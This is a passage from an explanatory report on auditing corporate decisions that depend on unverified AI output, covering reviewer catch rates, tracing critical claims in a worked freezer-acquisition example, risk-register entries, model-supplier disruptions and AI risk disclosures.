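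The team could instead review 20 drafts properly and let 80 through. If ten of the 100 contain a serious error, a random 20 will include two of them on average. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion article, gives the example of an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 once it introduces AI. A team that could review 10% of decisions before the change can review 2% after it. The article recommends deciding first which decisions AI may make, which need a named person and which must stay with people, and only then how much to sample. That seems right for decision papers too, since an hour spent checking the market size is worth more than an hour spread across a hundred drafts.

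A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second system may have needed less review because its errors were easier to predict, so reviewers spent less time on correct answers.

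The shortage of review hours is partly a choice. If AI cuts the time to write a draft from ten hours to two, a firm that still produces 20 drafts a week saves 160 hours, four times its reviewers' 40 hours. It runs short only if it uses the saved hours to produce more drafts.

### Changing how people sign off

The easiest change is to keep a warning on the screen that the AI may be wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which such warnings tended to improve people's judgement about when to rely on AI. Other interventions reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions. Four stronger changes are also worth examining, though the evidence for them is uneven.

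In some review designs, the reviewer writes down her own estimate before she sees the AI's. Researchers have tested designs of this kind, which they call cognitive forcing functions because they make people think about a problem before or while they receive help. Judging first does not remove the bias, since the pathologists did so and still abandoned 38 correct answers. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), military cadets and members of the public made an identification and then saw an AI's recommendation. The cadets switched to a wrong recommendation at a rate of 3.9%, and the public at 9.0%. These rates are low, but measuring the benefit of judging first would require a comparison with similar people who saw the AI's answer at the start. A written estimate also lets others see where the reviewer and the AI disagree. If the finance director had written down €900 million, the board could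 have asked about the difference.

To measure a reviewer's catch rate, an organisation can plant false claims in drafts, record where they are, and count how many the reviewer finds. If she finds 12 out of 20, her catch rate is about 60%. If she also found nine real errors in the same drafts, there were probably about 15, and she missed about six. With only 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be from about 40% to 80%. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, but difficulty varies widely. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of silent faults that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

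Most of the experiments above used planted errors to measure people's performance, so the method is well tested for that purpose. It may also improve the reviewing. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a website for labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and the website gave feedback on those. Among the remaining images, 20% of the cells were cancerous. When the share of cancerous cells among the known images was raised from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images but raised more false alarms. Board papers contain more varied errors than cell images, so the effect may not carry over. A firm that plants errors should tell its reviewers that it does so, and must remove every planted error before the paper reaches the board.

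The reviewer has to open each document that supports a critical claim and record the relevant passage. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that in AI-assisted legal drafting, this kind of check can catch an invented citation or a misquoted judgment, because the reviewer can look it up. A missing precedent is harder to catch because nothing in the draft points to it, so someone has to redo the research to find it. The same is true of a board paper that leaves out a competitor's new factory. The study offers no experimental evidence, but its reasoning is hard to fault. It also gives reviewers a reason to list briefly what a board paper should cover before they read it.

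Some indirect evidence supports requiring a specific check. Many of the programmers who missed silent faults had run general checks that would have given the same result with or without the fault. A finance director who confirms that the growth rates in a valuation add up is making the same mistake, because they would add up equally well from a false starting figure.

**Power to stop the decision.** Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, calls a reviewer without the time, training or authority to challenge an AI's answer "accountability theater". He wants every AI tool to have a named owner with the power to suspend unsafe use. Vincze sells AI governance services and offers no test of the idea, but a simple calculation supports his argument. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors but managers act on only half of her objections, the review stops 30% of errors. Serious doubts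 about the informant Curveball also failed to keep his claims out of the case for invading Iraq. Wiles similarly told HCAMag that every AI agent should have a human owner who answers for its mistakes.

### When people and AI do better together

AI assistance can improve people's work. SmartBrief's *The AI management advantage will decide the next productivity race* cites a study of 5,179 customer support agents whose productivity rose by 14% on average when they had an AI assistant. Novices and less skilled workers gained 34%, while the most skilled gained little. The article also cites an experiment in which AI helped consultants on tasks within its abilities. On one task beyond its abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Both studies compared people who had AI with people who did not. Showing that a person and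 an AI together do better than either alone also requires a comparison with the AI working by itself.

The more accurate an AI model is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its answers. If a model is right 90% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors, she adds five right answers per hundred. To improve accuracy overall, she must wrongly change fewer than five of the 90 answers that were already right, or about one in 18. If the model is right 99% of the time, correcting half of its errors adds only half a right answer per hundred, so she must wrongly change fewer than about one in 200 of the right answers. Few people could do that by reading a paper and changing whatever looked odd.

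A reviewer can catch an AI's errors if she has better evidence than the model had. Customs data, a competitor's accounts or a call to a customer can show that a market figure is wrong, and will seldom lead her to reject a correct one. She also needs enough time to use that evidence and a way to tell which answers need checking. One approach is selective prediction, in which the AI withholds an answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of healthcare workers, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which people miss a real problem.

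## How an audit traces a decision back to its sources

An audit for single-model dependency starts from a decision and works back to the evidence behind it. The auditor takes five steps:

1. Select decisions by how much the company would lose if they were wrong and how hard they would be to reverse.
2. List the claims in each decision paper.
3. Mark a claim as critical if the decision would change were the claim false.
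4. Trace each critical claim to its origin.
5. Record which critical claims have had an independent check.

Internal auditors can apply these steps to past decisions. A colleague who did not write the paper can also apply them before the vote, while the decision can still be changed. Most published guidance starts from the AI system rather than the decision, so a firm that wants this kind of audit has to piece together its own method.

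### Choosing the decisions

Board minutes and records of large approvals are a better starting point for an audit than a list of decisions known to involve AI. They cover decisions regardless of which tools staff used, so they include decisions based on AI claims that nobody flagged, which the list would miss.

The amount a company puts at risk depends on both the size of the commitment and how easily the company can reverse it. A four-year, €10 million software contract that the company can cancel after three months puts about €600,000 at risk, provided somebody notices the problem in time. A €3 million machine that nobody else would buy puts the full €3 million at risk. The freezer acquisition ranks near the top for both size and difficulty of reversal, because the company could not expect to resell the business for €140 million once buyers knew the market was half the supposed size.

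Small decisions can also add up. If a sales team uses a chatbot's suggested rule to set credit limits for 5,000 customers, the auditor should treat the rule as one large decision. She should also check a few low-ranked decisions at random, since the people who ranked them may have misjudged the stakes.

### Finding the critical claims

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false. "The market is worth €1.8 billion and growing at 9%" contains two claims, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

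The list should include assumptions that the paper never states, such as that no rival is about to open a factory. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) gives an example of how such gaps arise. COSO is a committee of five American accounting and auditing bodies that publishes a framework for internal control, the procedures a company uses to keep its operations and reports reliable. In the example, a marketing team used AI to summarise competitors' product launches. One data feed stopped updating, so the summaries left out a major competitor's new product, an omission that a reader could have missed even after checking every sentence.

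For each claim, the auditor asks the people who made the decision what they would have done if the claim had been false. A lower price, different terms or a delay all count as a change to the decision. She should ask before telling them where the claim came from, because directors who learn that a chatbot supplied a number may be tempted to say it never mattered.

She also needs to know how wrong the claim would have to be to change the decision. The board would not have cared whether the freezer market was worth €1.8 billion or €1.7 billion. Suppose the valuation supports the €140 million price as long as the market is worth at least €1.3 billion. A checker then only has to find out whether the market is worth at least that much, and a rough estimate may be enough.

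Testing claims one at a time can miss claims that matter together. Suppose a paper forecasts savings on freight and on packaging, and the deal would still pay if either forecast were wrong but not if both were. If both forecasts came from the same chatbot, one bad assumption about fuel prices could make both wrong. The auditor should therefore also ask, for each source, whether the board would have gone ahead if everything from that source were false. If not, the auditor should mark all of that source's claims.

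Suppose the freezer company's board paper makes 40 claims, of which 12 are critical by these tests. If each claim takes a day to trace, tracing only the critical ones saves the auditor 28 days.

### Tracing the twelve claims

The auditor's first pass through the documents gives this result:

| Where the trail leads | Critical claims |
|---|---|
| One chatbot and nothing else (7) | The market is worth €1.8 billion; it is growing at 9%; the target has 4% of it; freezers last ten years; rivals' profit margins are about 30%; no rival is building a factory; no new refrigerant rule will force a redesign before 2030 |
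| A consultant's report, drafted with AI and never checked (3) | Buyers would pay 5% more for efficient freezers; merging the sales teams would save €6 million a year; the largest hospital customers would stay after a takeover |
| Audited accounts (2) | The target's sales were €72 million last year; its debt is €15 million |

The two claims from the accounts are well supported once she has confirmed the amount, the year and the company in the accounts themselves. The accounts support only what they cover, so last year's audited sales are not evidence of sales five years from now.

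The target's market share shows how an unverified figure can spread. Someone divided the audited sales of €72 million by the chatbot's market size of €1.8 billion to get 4%. The arithmetic is right, but the share is only as reliable as the market size. If the market is really worth €900 million, the target already has 8% of it and less room to grow.

One such claim is enough for a single-model dependency, and this decision has seven.

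Another firm wrote the consultant's report, but the report may not be an independent source, because nobody yet knows where the consultant got its three claims. The consultant may have interviewed hospital buyers, in which case the report contains new evidence. It may have asked the same chatbot as the analyst, in which case 10 of the 12 critical claims depend on one model. Or it may have used a different chatbot, which could still make some of the same errors as the analyst's.

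The same doubt applies if the report repeats the €1.8 billion figure and the deal team cites it as confirmation. Until the auditor has seen the consultant's working papers, she should record the origin as unknown and not count the report as an independent source, though she need not treat its claims as false.

The auditor can ask the consultant for interview notes, spreadsheets, source lists and any saved chatbot exchanges. The company is more likely to get them if the contract gives it a right to inspect them. In its AI auditing framework, the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, recommends a right-to-audit clause in agreements with AI suppliers (Portuguese text, *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial*, 2024). The same clause would be useful in a contract with a consultant.

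Suppose the consultant provides notes from 20 interviews that support the claim about prices, but has only a second chatbot's answers to support the claims about savings and hospital customers. Nine critical claims now rest on AI output alone, seven on one model and two on another. The other three have evidence that didn't come from AI.

### Matching the check to the claim

The checker tests a citation by opening the source and looking for the claim. She tests a figure by recomputing it, preferably from different inputs. Suppose Europe has 100,000 laboratories with nine freezers each, and they replace each freezer every ten years for €10,000. Replacement sales would then be 90,000 freezers a year, or €900 million, well below the €1.3 billion needed to justify the price.

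However, the ten-year freezer life also came from the chatbot. If freezers last only five years, the same calculation gives €1.8 billion. The recomputation isn't an independent check until she confirms the freezers' lifespan from maintenance records or warranty data. It still helps, because it replaces a vague question about the market with a narrow one that a hospital's maintenance department could answer.

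A judgement needs review by someone who knows the subject. A lawyer who specialises in refrigerants, for example, can say whether new rules are likely before 2030. The lawyer should answer before seeing the chatbot's view and explain the reasons, because an expert who only passes on a chatbot's answer adds nothing. Experts may also have an interest in the outcome. The target's head of sales knows its hospital customers well but may want the deal to go through, so the buyer should try to ask some of the customers. For forecasts and other judgements, COSO recommends qualified reviewers and a record of any disagreement among them.

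Until the result is known, a checker can compare a forecast of 9% growth with growth in past years and see how earlier forecasts from the same source turned out. COSO recommends a similar comparison for a company's own AI forecasts.

Claims that something does not exist are the hardest to check. The checker will not find a document showing that no rival is building a freezer factory. She can search planning applications and the trade press and ask equipment suppliers, and finding one such factory would disprove the claim. If she finds none, the claim becomes more likely, by an amount that depends on how likely she was to find a factory if one existed.

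A second model helps auditors find disagreements that need closer checking. COSO goes further and lists comparison across "independent AI models" among the leading ways to make AI controls reliable. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them should not be enough to complete the entry for a critical claim.

COSO also gives auditors a way to decide whether a check took place. In its example, AI software matches accounting entries to supporting documents. The company is relying on the AI if a manager approves the matches after looking only at the AI's output, but not if an employee redoes the matching for all the entries or a sample of them and documents the review. COSO wrote this definition for controls over financial reporting, but it also applies to a board paper. A finance director who reads the chatbot's market estimate and finds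 it reasonable has relied on the chatbot, even if she signed off on the estimate.

### How much a sample can show

The auditor should check every critical claim. A random sample of ten of the 40 claims would include only three critical ones on average and would have a 75% chance of omitting the market size.

Sampling is more useful for estimating how common faults are among background claims, or across many papers. But a serious problem can go undetected in a small sample. If 10% of claims are faulty, a random sample of ten has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of containing no faulty claims. Likewise, if one past deal in ten had a single-model dependency, auditors who review ten deals would have a 35% chance of finding none.

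If *n* random checks find no faults, the 95% upper confidence limit on the fault rate is the value of *p* that satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. At any higher rate, *n* clean checks would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Checks without a fault | Highest plausible fault rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger samples, dividing three by the number of checks gives nearly the same answer. If thirty checks find no faults, almost one claim in ten could still be faulty, so an auditor who reports "no exceptions found" should also report that limit.

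These figures assume a large pool of claims. If a paper has 40 claims and four are faulty, a sample of ten would miss all four 30% of the time instead of 35%. If a sample of 30 were all sound, an auditor could conclude with the same level of confidence that no more than two of the remaining ten were faulty.

The figures also assume that the checker recognises every fault. If she notices only half, a sample of ten drawn from claims with a 10% fault rate will look clean 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Faults tend to cluster, because someone who lets a chatbot write one reference often lets it write the rest. Thirty claims from one careful analyst's paper are weak evidence about her colleagues' work, so a sample meant to describe the whole company should draw on many papers and authors.

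### Finding out where a claim came from

The auditor has four main kinds of evidence about a claim's origin, and each can fail in a different way.

Declarations of AI use are the easiest records for an auditor to collect. They show where to start, but they can leave out tools, as Deloitte's did in Australia. A blank declaration is therefore weak evidence that nobody used AI.

Logs of prompts and answers are the best record of an exchange with a model. Where AI affects areas of significant impact, COSO wants companies to have enough information for an investigation, such as prompts, outputs, the model's version and settings, any plug-ins, and the system messages, which are standing instructions that users often don't see. IBM Promontory's *AI Governance and Risk Management*, a guide for banks from a consulting arm of IBM, adds the documents that the software retrieved for the model, the decisions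 that followed and what reviewers did. It recommends keeping all this in a store that nobody can alter.

Even a complete log does not show whether an answer ended up in a board paper. If 2,000 employees each ask a chatbot five questions a day, the log grows by 10,000 entries a day. The auditor can search it for a distinctive figure such as "1.8 billion", but the search will miss the figure if someone rounded it or converted it to dollars. IBM Promontory advises banks to link log entries to business events. In an acquisition, the simplest way to do this would be for the analyst to put the deal's reference number in the conversation's title.

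Most office software keeps a history of edits to each document, which can show when the €1.8 billion figure first appeared there and whose account added it. The history usually doesn't show where the text came from. It also doesn't carry over when someone copies a passage into a new file, so the auditor has to compare dates across files to find the earliest one that contains the figure.

Interviews can fill the gaps, because the analyst may be the only person who knows that the number came from a chatbot. But her memory will fade, and she may fear blame. "Show me how you got this number" is a better opening than "Did you use AI?", because it invites her to open her files and doesn't sound like an accusation.

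These kinds of evidence work best together. Document history might show that someone using the analyst's account added the figure to the market overview on 3 March. The auditor can then read that account's log entries for the day and use the interview mainly to learn what the analyst did with the answer.

### Tools that nobody approved

If the log for 3 March contains nothing about freezers, the analyst may have found the figure in a book, or she may have used a chatbot on her own phone. COSO uses the common term "shadow AI" for AI that people use without the IT department's oversight. It considers this risk inherent in the technology, because anyone can start using a chatbot without special skills or equipment.

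COSO recommends regular scans or surveys to find such tools. IBM Promontory describes software that searches a bank's cloud accounts, code and connections to outside services for AI systems missing from its records. Such a search could find a model a developer had built into the bank's website, but not a question typed on a private phone over a mobile network. An anonymous survey can estimate how common private use is, but it cannot identify which board papers that use affected.

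Some staff use AI without knowing it. An analyst who copies an AI-generated summary from a customer database, for example, may sincerely declare that she used no AI. In *AI Is Here*, the accounting firm Weaver advises auditors to look for AI inside third-party products such as personnel, customer-management and marketing software.

Punishing people who admit to using an unapproved tool would make the next audit harder. A company could promise not to discipline anyone who reports such use before a vote, and keep penalties for those who conceal it. The audit can still proceed without an admission. If the analyst can't or won't say where the market size came from, the auditor records the origin as unknown, and the claim needs the same independent check as one known to come from a chatbot.

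### Why asking again may give a different answer

An auditor without a log may be tempted to put the question to the chatbot again. The new answer may differ for several reasons:

- The software normally picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently.
- The developer may have updated or withdrawn the model, or changed its standing instructions.
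- A chatbot with web search may find different pages.
- The auditor may not know the analyst's exact wording or what she had typed earlier in the conversation.

COSO warns that such changes can happen without visible notice. In one of its cases, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. A vendor's update to the software that turned scanned pages into text made the results worse, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. An auditor who had rerun the contracts before the team restored it would have blamed the original reviewers for errors they never saw. Users of a public chatbot usually can't restore an old version.

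If the chatbot now gives €1.1 billion, that doesn't prove that the analyst invented her figure. If it gives €1.8 billion again, her account is more credible, but the repeated figure is hardly any evidence about the freezer market. Repeating the question can still show how much the answers vary. If ten attempts give figures from €0.9 billion to €2.4 billion, the board should not have accepted a single number without a range.

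If a log is missing, the auditor cannot establish exactly what the analyst saw, which matters when she is judging how people behaved. She can still find out whether the claim is true by checking it against customs data and competitors' accounts. She should record what the analyst saw and whether the claim is true in separate columns, because a board may have had no support for a figure that turns out to be right. In that case the company should fix its process even though the deal is sound.

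### What published frameworks ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which it is now revising. NIST asks organisations in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) to have a way to inventory their AI systems, and to document a system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output. The freezer company could meet both requests with an entry stating that the strategy team uses a chatbot for market research and that an employee reviews the answers. The entry would be accurate, but it would not show that a €140 million purchase rested on one of those answers.

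The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. NIST compared its own framework with the standard's final draft and matched the framework's inventory request to items on documenting data, tools, computing systems and staff. By that comparison, the standard's nearest equivalent to the inventory also records what goes into AI systems, not the decisions that come out of them.

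The IIA tells auditors to begin by asking how the organisation uses AI, usually starting with the IT department. The auditors then help managers build an inventory of which departments use AI, for what purpose, with which tools and under whose supervision. The IIA also calls for logs that make AI-supported processes traceable. It wants auditors to understand how people examine the output, which comes close to asking about independent checks. But most of its detailed advice is about AI projects, with their goals, data, tests and measures of success, rather than an analyst's question to a chatbot. The IIA expects that auditors will probably be able to give only limited assurance about AI.

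Some inventories link systems more closely to decisions. Weaver suggests recording the type of decision each system supports, which would at least help an auditor trace a chatbot to the acquisitions team. The IIA's *The Catalyst for Strong AI Governance* relays PwC's advice to keep a living inventory, partly to assess how heavily a company depends on particular vendors. That is a good use of an inventory, but it addresses dependence on suppliers rather than the sources of a particular decision.

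COSO comes closest to tracing decisions. It recommends an inventory of AI uses as an early step. It says companies should treat AI output as claims that need validation, and staff should verify a chatbot's answers before putting them in official records. For forecasts and analyses, it wants decision memos to include the sources, the model's version and its known limitations. It also suggests measuring the share of decisions that a reviewer has signed off. If this advice had been followed, the freezer company's directors would have been told that a chatbot had estimated the market. But COSO does not ask anyone to identify the claims that would change the decision, or to trace a consultant's claims back through the consultant's own sources.

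These documents recommend practices and are poor evidence of what organisations do. COSO's cases involve unnamed teams, and none traces a finished decision back to its sources. The logs IBM Promontory proposes would let a bank connect a decision to the prompt behind it, but the firm sells AI governance services and software, and its guide names no bank that keeps such logs. Staff at the Australian department that hired Deloitte did something similar to tracing when they looked up every reference in the firm's report, but only after Deloitte had delivered it. Checking references also does not establish which ones the recommendations depended on.

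Starting with an inventory is practical because a company has far fewer AI tools than decisions, and an auditor who knows the tools also knows which logs to request. But an inventory can't include a chatbot on a private phone or a model that a consultant used, and those were the hardest origins to trace in the acquisition. An auditor can find them by working back from decisions, but this takes about a day for each critical claim.

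The auditor can then use the results to improve the company's inventory. In the freezer example, nine critical claims came from AI. If the inventory lists the tool behind only seven of them, the auditor has found a gap that a survey of the IT department would have missed, and she can ask which other papers used the same consultant.

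## What goes into the risk register

The audit of the freezer acquisition found nine critical claims supported only by a chatbot's answer. The company's managers can act on these claims before signing the contract only if someone records them where the managers will look, usually in the risk register.

A usable entry covers one decision and states what is still in doubt. An entry such as "AI may produce errors" is too general, because it would be equally true if the company had verified all twelve critical claims in a board paper or none of them. Its owner therefore has nothing to check and cannot tell whether the risk is growing. Adding "staff training and human oversight" as the control hardly helps, because it doesn't specify which claims to review or against what evidence.

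### An entry for the acquisition

This entry covers the market size. The board has approved the purchase, but the company has not yet signed.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Buy the freezer maker for €140 million. Board vote 12 May, signing date 30 June. |
| Critical claim | The European market is worth at least €1.3 billion a year. The board paper gives €1.8 billion. |
| Model and version | Chatbot answer of 3 March. Version unknown, exchange not saved. |
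| Check done | Estimate from the number of laboratories: €900 million if freezers last ten years. The ten years also came from the chatbot. |
| Remaining doubt | The market reaches €1.3 billion only if freezers last less than seven years. Nobody has looked at maintenance records. |
| Owner | Head of acquisitions, who may not sign until the check is complete. |
| Reopens if | Records show that freezers last seven years or more; a source for the market size fails; a change in the deal's terms raises the €1.3 billion threshold. |

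The seven-year figure comes from the checker's own estimate. Replacing Europe's 900,000 laboratory freezers at €10,000 each would cost €9 billion, or €1.3 billion a year over 6.9 years. The entry therefore reduces a €140 million question to one that a few hospital maintenance departments could answer in a week. The other eight claims need their own lines for the claim, check and doubt, but they can share the decision, owner and signing date.

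"Version unknown" is a proper entry, since it shows later readers that nobody can repeat the question on the same model. Even a recorded version may not stay available for long. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5 and o3 would stop answering requests from customers' own software on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

Companies should reopen only some decisions when a model's version changes. If a company uses a model to forecast sales every month, its tests of the old version don't cover the new version's forecasts, so it should review its decision to rely on them. The release alone is no reason to reopen the freezer purchase, because it doesn't change how many freezers laboratories buy. If the new version gives a very different market size, the company has a reason to bring the check forward, but the new answer is as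 unverified as the old one.

A failed citation or a changed assumption directly affects the claim. For example, if interest rates rise, the purchase might pay off only if the market is worth at least €1.5 billion. The claim that the market exceeds €1.3 billion could still be true, but it would no longer support the price.

The signing date matters because reopening a decision gets more expensive with time. Before 30 June, the company can walk away or ask for a lower price. Once it owns the business, it can usually only hold back later spending, such as on a planned second factory. An entry with no date may go unreviewed until after the loss, when it can only help explain what went wrong.

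### How a supplier entry differs

A supplier-dependency entry has to cover disruption to the service, whether caused by an outage, a price rise, the withdrawal of a model or a vendor's refusal to serve. For the freezer company, it might record that the strategy team uses one chatbot for market research and can manage without it for three days, and that staff last tried the fallback in April.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and customers lost access three days later with almost no warning. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to keep Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers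 at Amazon could get round some of Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Sessions already running on the model ended in an error, and requests from customers' software failed, according to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), from the Estonian technology site am.ee. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 19 days.

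The vendor's other models kept working throughout, so a customer with a tested fallback to one of them could have carried on. That was partly luck, because the order covered only two models. A fallback from the same vendor is little use if the vendor's whole service goes down.

The second case came with eleven weeks' notice and ended without a shutdown. OpenAI supplied models to Cursor, a software-writing tool that SpaceX later bought. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract with Cursor, and proposed to cut off access on 12 November. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of use, and the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of control.

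On 12 November, OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's French report *OpenAI fait volte-face*. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI agreed to keep supplying the tool, by then called Grok Build, and to offer its more capable Astra models there to more developers. Clubic notes that OpenAI has not explained the reversal.

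Businesses that used OpenAI's models through Cursor had no part in this dispute, but were put at risk when the intermediary changed owners. A supplier entry should therefore name the model's developer as well as the vendor that sends the invoice, and should list a takeover of either as a possible cause. Developers still had a fallback because they could connect Cursor to OpenAI with their own accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Preparing that fallback and waiting would have been cheaper than switching to another tool in September, which proved unnecessary, though businesses couldn't have known that at the time.

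When a provider withdraws a model, the replacement may cost more. According to TecAdmin's comparison, OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input text and two and a half times as much for output text. TecAdmin suggests testing a cheaper model first for bulk work such as summaries.

Disruption at a supplier can change which model produces the next claim, although none of these events made an earlier answer false. During the suspension, Anthropic ran new sessions on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8. Since July, it has also sent requests blocked by Fable 5's safety filter to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Someone who fills in the register from memory a month later could easily name the wrong model, and any accuracy record the company has for Fable 5 doesn't apply to the substitute. The person making the entry should copy the model's name from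 the exchange.

### What a score leaves out

Many registers rank risks by a score. The risk's owner rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each, then multiplies the two, so the worst possible score is 25. The method is quick and lets a board compare a hundred risks on one page.

The product of the likelihood and impact scores can be badly misleading, because each step on the scale covers a wide range. Suppose a likelihood of 1 means below 5%, 2 means 5% to 20%, and 5 means above 80%. An impact of 2 means a loss of €100,000 to €1 million, 3 means up to €10 million, and 5 means more than €50 million. Suppose also that the company would lose €60 million if it bought the freezer maker and the market were too small.

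| Risk | Chance | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The freezer market is too small | 10% | €60 million | 2 × 5 = 10 | €6 million |
| The chatbot is down for a day or more | 90% | €200,000 | 5 × 2 = 10 | €180,000 |

The scores are equal, but the expected loss from the first risk is 33 times that from the second. Writing the chance and the loss in ordinary units avoids this problem and takes no longer.

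The 10% chance of error is harder to estimate. A company that has measured how often a model is right on similar questions has some basis for an estimate. Most won't have such a record for market sizes, so a range such as 3% to 30% would better reflect their uncertainty. Often the decision to check is the same across the whole range. If checking maintenance records costs €5,000 and has an 80% chance of exposing a false figure, it is worth doing whenever the chance of error is above about one in 10,000 (€5,000 divided by 80% of €60 million).

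Owners also tend to enter a second score for the risk after controls, and this score may be too low. An owner who writes "human review" and lowers the likelihood from 4 to 1 is assuming that reviewers catch nearly everything. In the experiments on reviewers, they often missed at least half of the errors. If a reviewer catches half, a 60% chance of error falls to 30%, which is still far above the lowest band. Owners should base the reduction on a measured catch rate, and leave the likelihood unchanged if they don't have one.

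### Adding up by model

Registers usually list risks one at a time, and a company can have fifty small entries that all depend on the same model. Suppose it makes fifty decisions in a year, each based on an unchecked claim from that model and each with a 2% chance of a serious error. The expected number of serious errors is one even if the errors are correlated, but the spread around that number depends on how correlated they are.

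If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly *k* failures is C(50, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(50 − *k*), where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* decisions out of fifty. Adding the results for *k* from 0 to 4 gives 99.7%, so the chance of five or more failures is 0.3%. At the other extreme, a single fault causes every failure, such as an outdated tax rule that the model applies in every valuation. There is then a 2% chance that all fifty decisions fail and a 98% chance that none does. The middle column below assumes a 1% chance of a fault that hits every decision, plus independent errors that bring each decision's total chance of failure to 2%.

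| | Independent errors | Half the risk shared | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 36% | 60% | 98% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that all fifty fail | practically zero | 1% | 2% |

If each failure costs €10 million and the company can absorb €45 million of losses, it survives four failures but not five. A fully shared fault then makes ruin about six times as likely as independent errors do, although the average loss is the same. A shared fault is also harder to anticipate, because the company will most likely see no failures until everything fails at once. With independent errors, it would probably see one within a year or two and learn from it.

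The scores don't show any of this. Each of the fifty entries scores 3 (likelihood 1, impact 3), which puts it near the bottom of the register. Even if somebody combines them into one entry with a 2% chance of losing €500 million, the score is only 5, half that of a chatbot outage. The company needs a total in euros for each model, covering every decision that still has an unchecked critical claim from that model.

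Real cases will usually fall between the columns. An outdated tax rule would make the valuations wrong but wouldn't affect a decision about office cleaning. The total for a model is therefore the most that a shared fault in it could destroy, and the likely loss is usually smaller. The total can also be too low, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so the same fault may affect decisions that relied on other models.

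The register should total claims by underlying model rather than product name, because several products can run on one model. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Cursor's customers were using models from OpenAI. The totals should include consultants' claims when the company knows which model produced them. Claims of unknown origin should have a separate line, and if that line is the largest, the company doesn't yet know where its exposure lies.

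A company can then limit the total for each model, much as a bank limits what it lends to one borrower. If a model's total exceeds the limit, the company can move some of the work to another model, but this helps only to the extent that the two models make different errors. Checking the claims independently works better. Once an independent check has confirmed the size of the freezer market, the company no longer relies on the chatbot for that figure. It can remove the purchase from the total once independent checks have also confirmed the other AI claims behind it.

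### Numbers to watch

Two indicators cover most of what a board needs to follow each quarter. One is the share of critical claims that have had an independent check. For the freezer acquisition, that share was 3 out of 12, or 25%.

A deal team under pressure can raise the share of critical claims that have been checked without checking any more of them. If three of a paper's 12 critical claims have been checked, the team can raise the share from 25% to 75% by no longer classing eight of the unchecked claims as critical. The company should therefore also track how many critical claims each paper lists, and have someone outside the team pick the critical claims again in a few papers. The share also gives every claim the same weight. A paper could reach 92% with only the market size unchecked, so the board should see a list of the unchecked claims beside the percentage.

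The other indicator is the share of sampled citations that fail, either because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. Suppose a checker opens 50 citations from the quarter's board papers and four fail. The failure rate is 8%, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, so a drop to two failures the next quarter wouldn't be enough to show improvement. The two kinds of failure should be counted separately, because an invented source is a reason to check the rest of its list, while a misread page may be a single slip.

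The share of critical claims with an unknown origin and the largest total for any one model are also worth adding. The first shows how much of the rest is guesswork. Each number needs a threshold, agreed in advance, at which someone must act. Without one, a fall in the share of checked claims from 60% to 40% may lead only to discussion.

### What companies disclose

Outsiders rarely see a company's risk register, but they can read the list of material risks in the Form 10-K, the annual report that large US listed companies file with the securities regulator. The most quoted count of AI in those lists is *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500*, by Andrew Jones of The Conference Board, a business think tank (October 2025). He found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023, according to the summary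 on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025). CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025) gives the 2024 share as 58% and notes that the study counted robotics and automation as AI, along with language models.

The 72% figure is out of date because it covers only filings available by mid-August 2025. The Conference Board's count to December 2025 puts the share at 83% (*In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, 2026).

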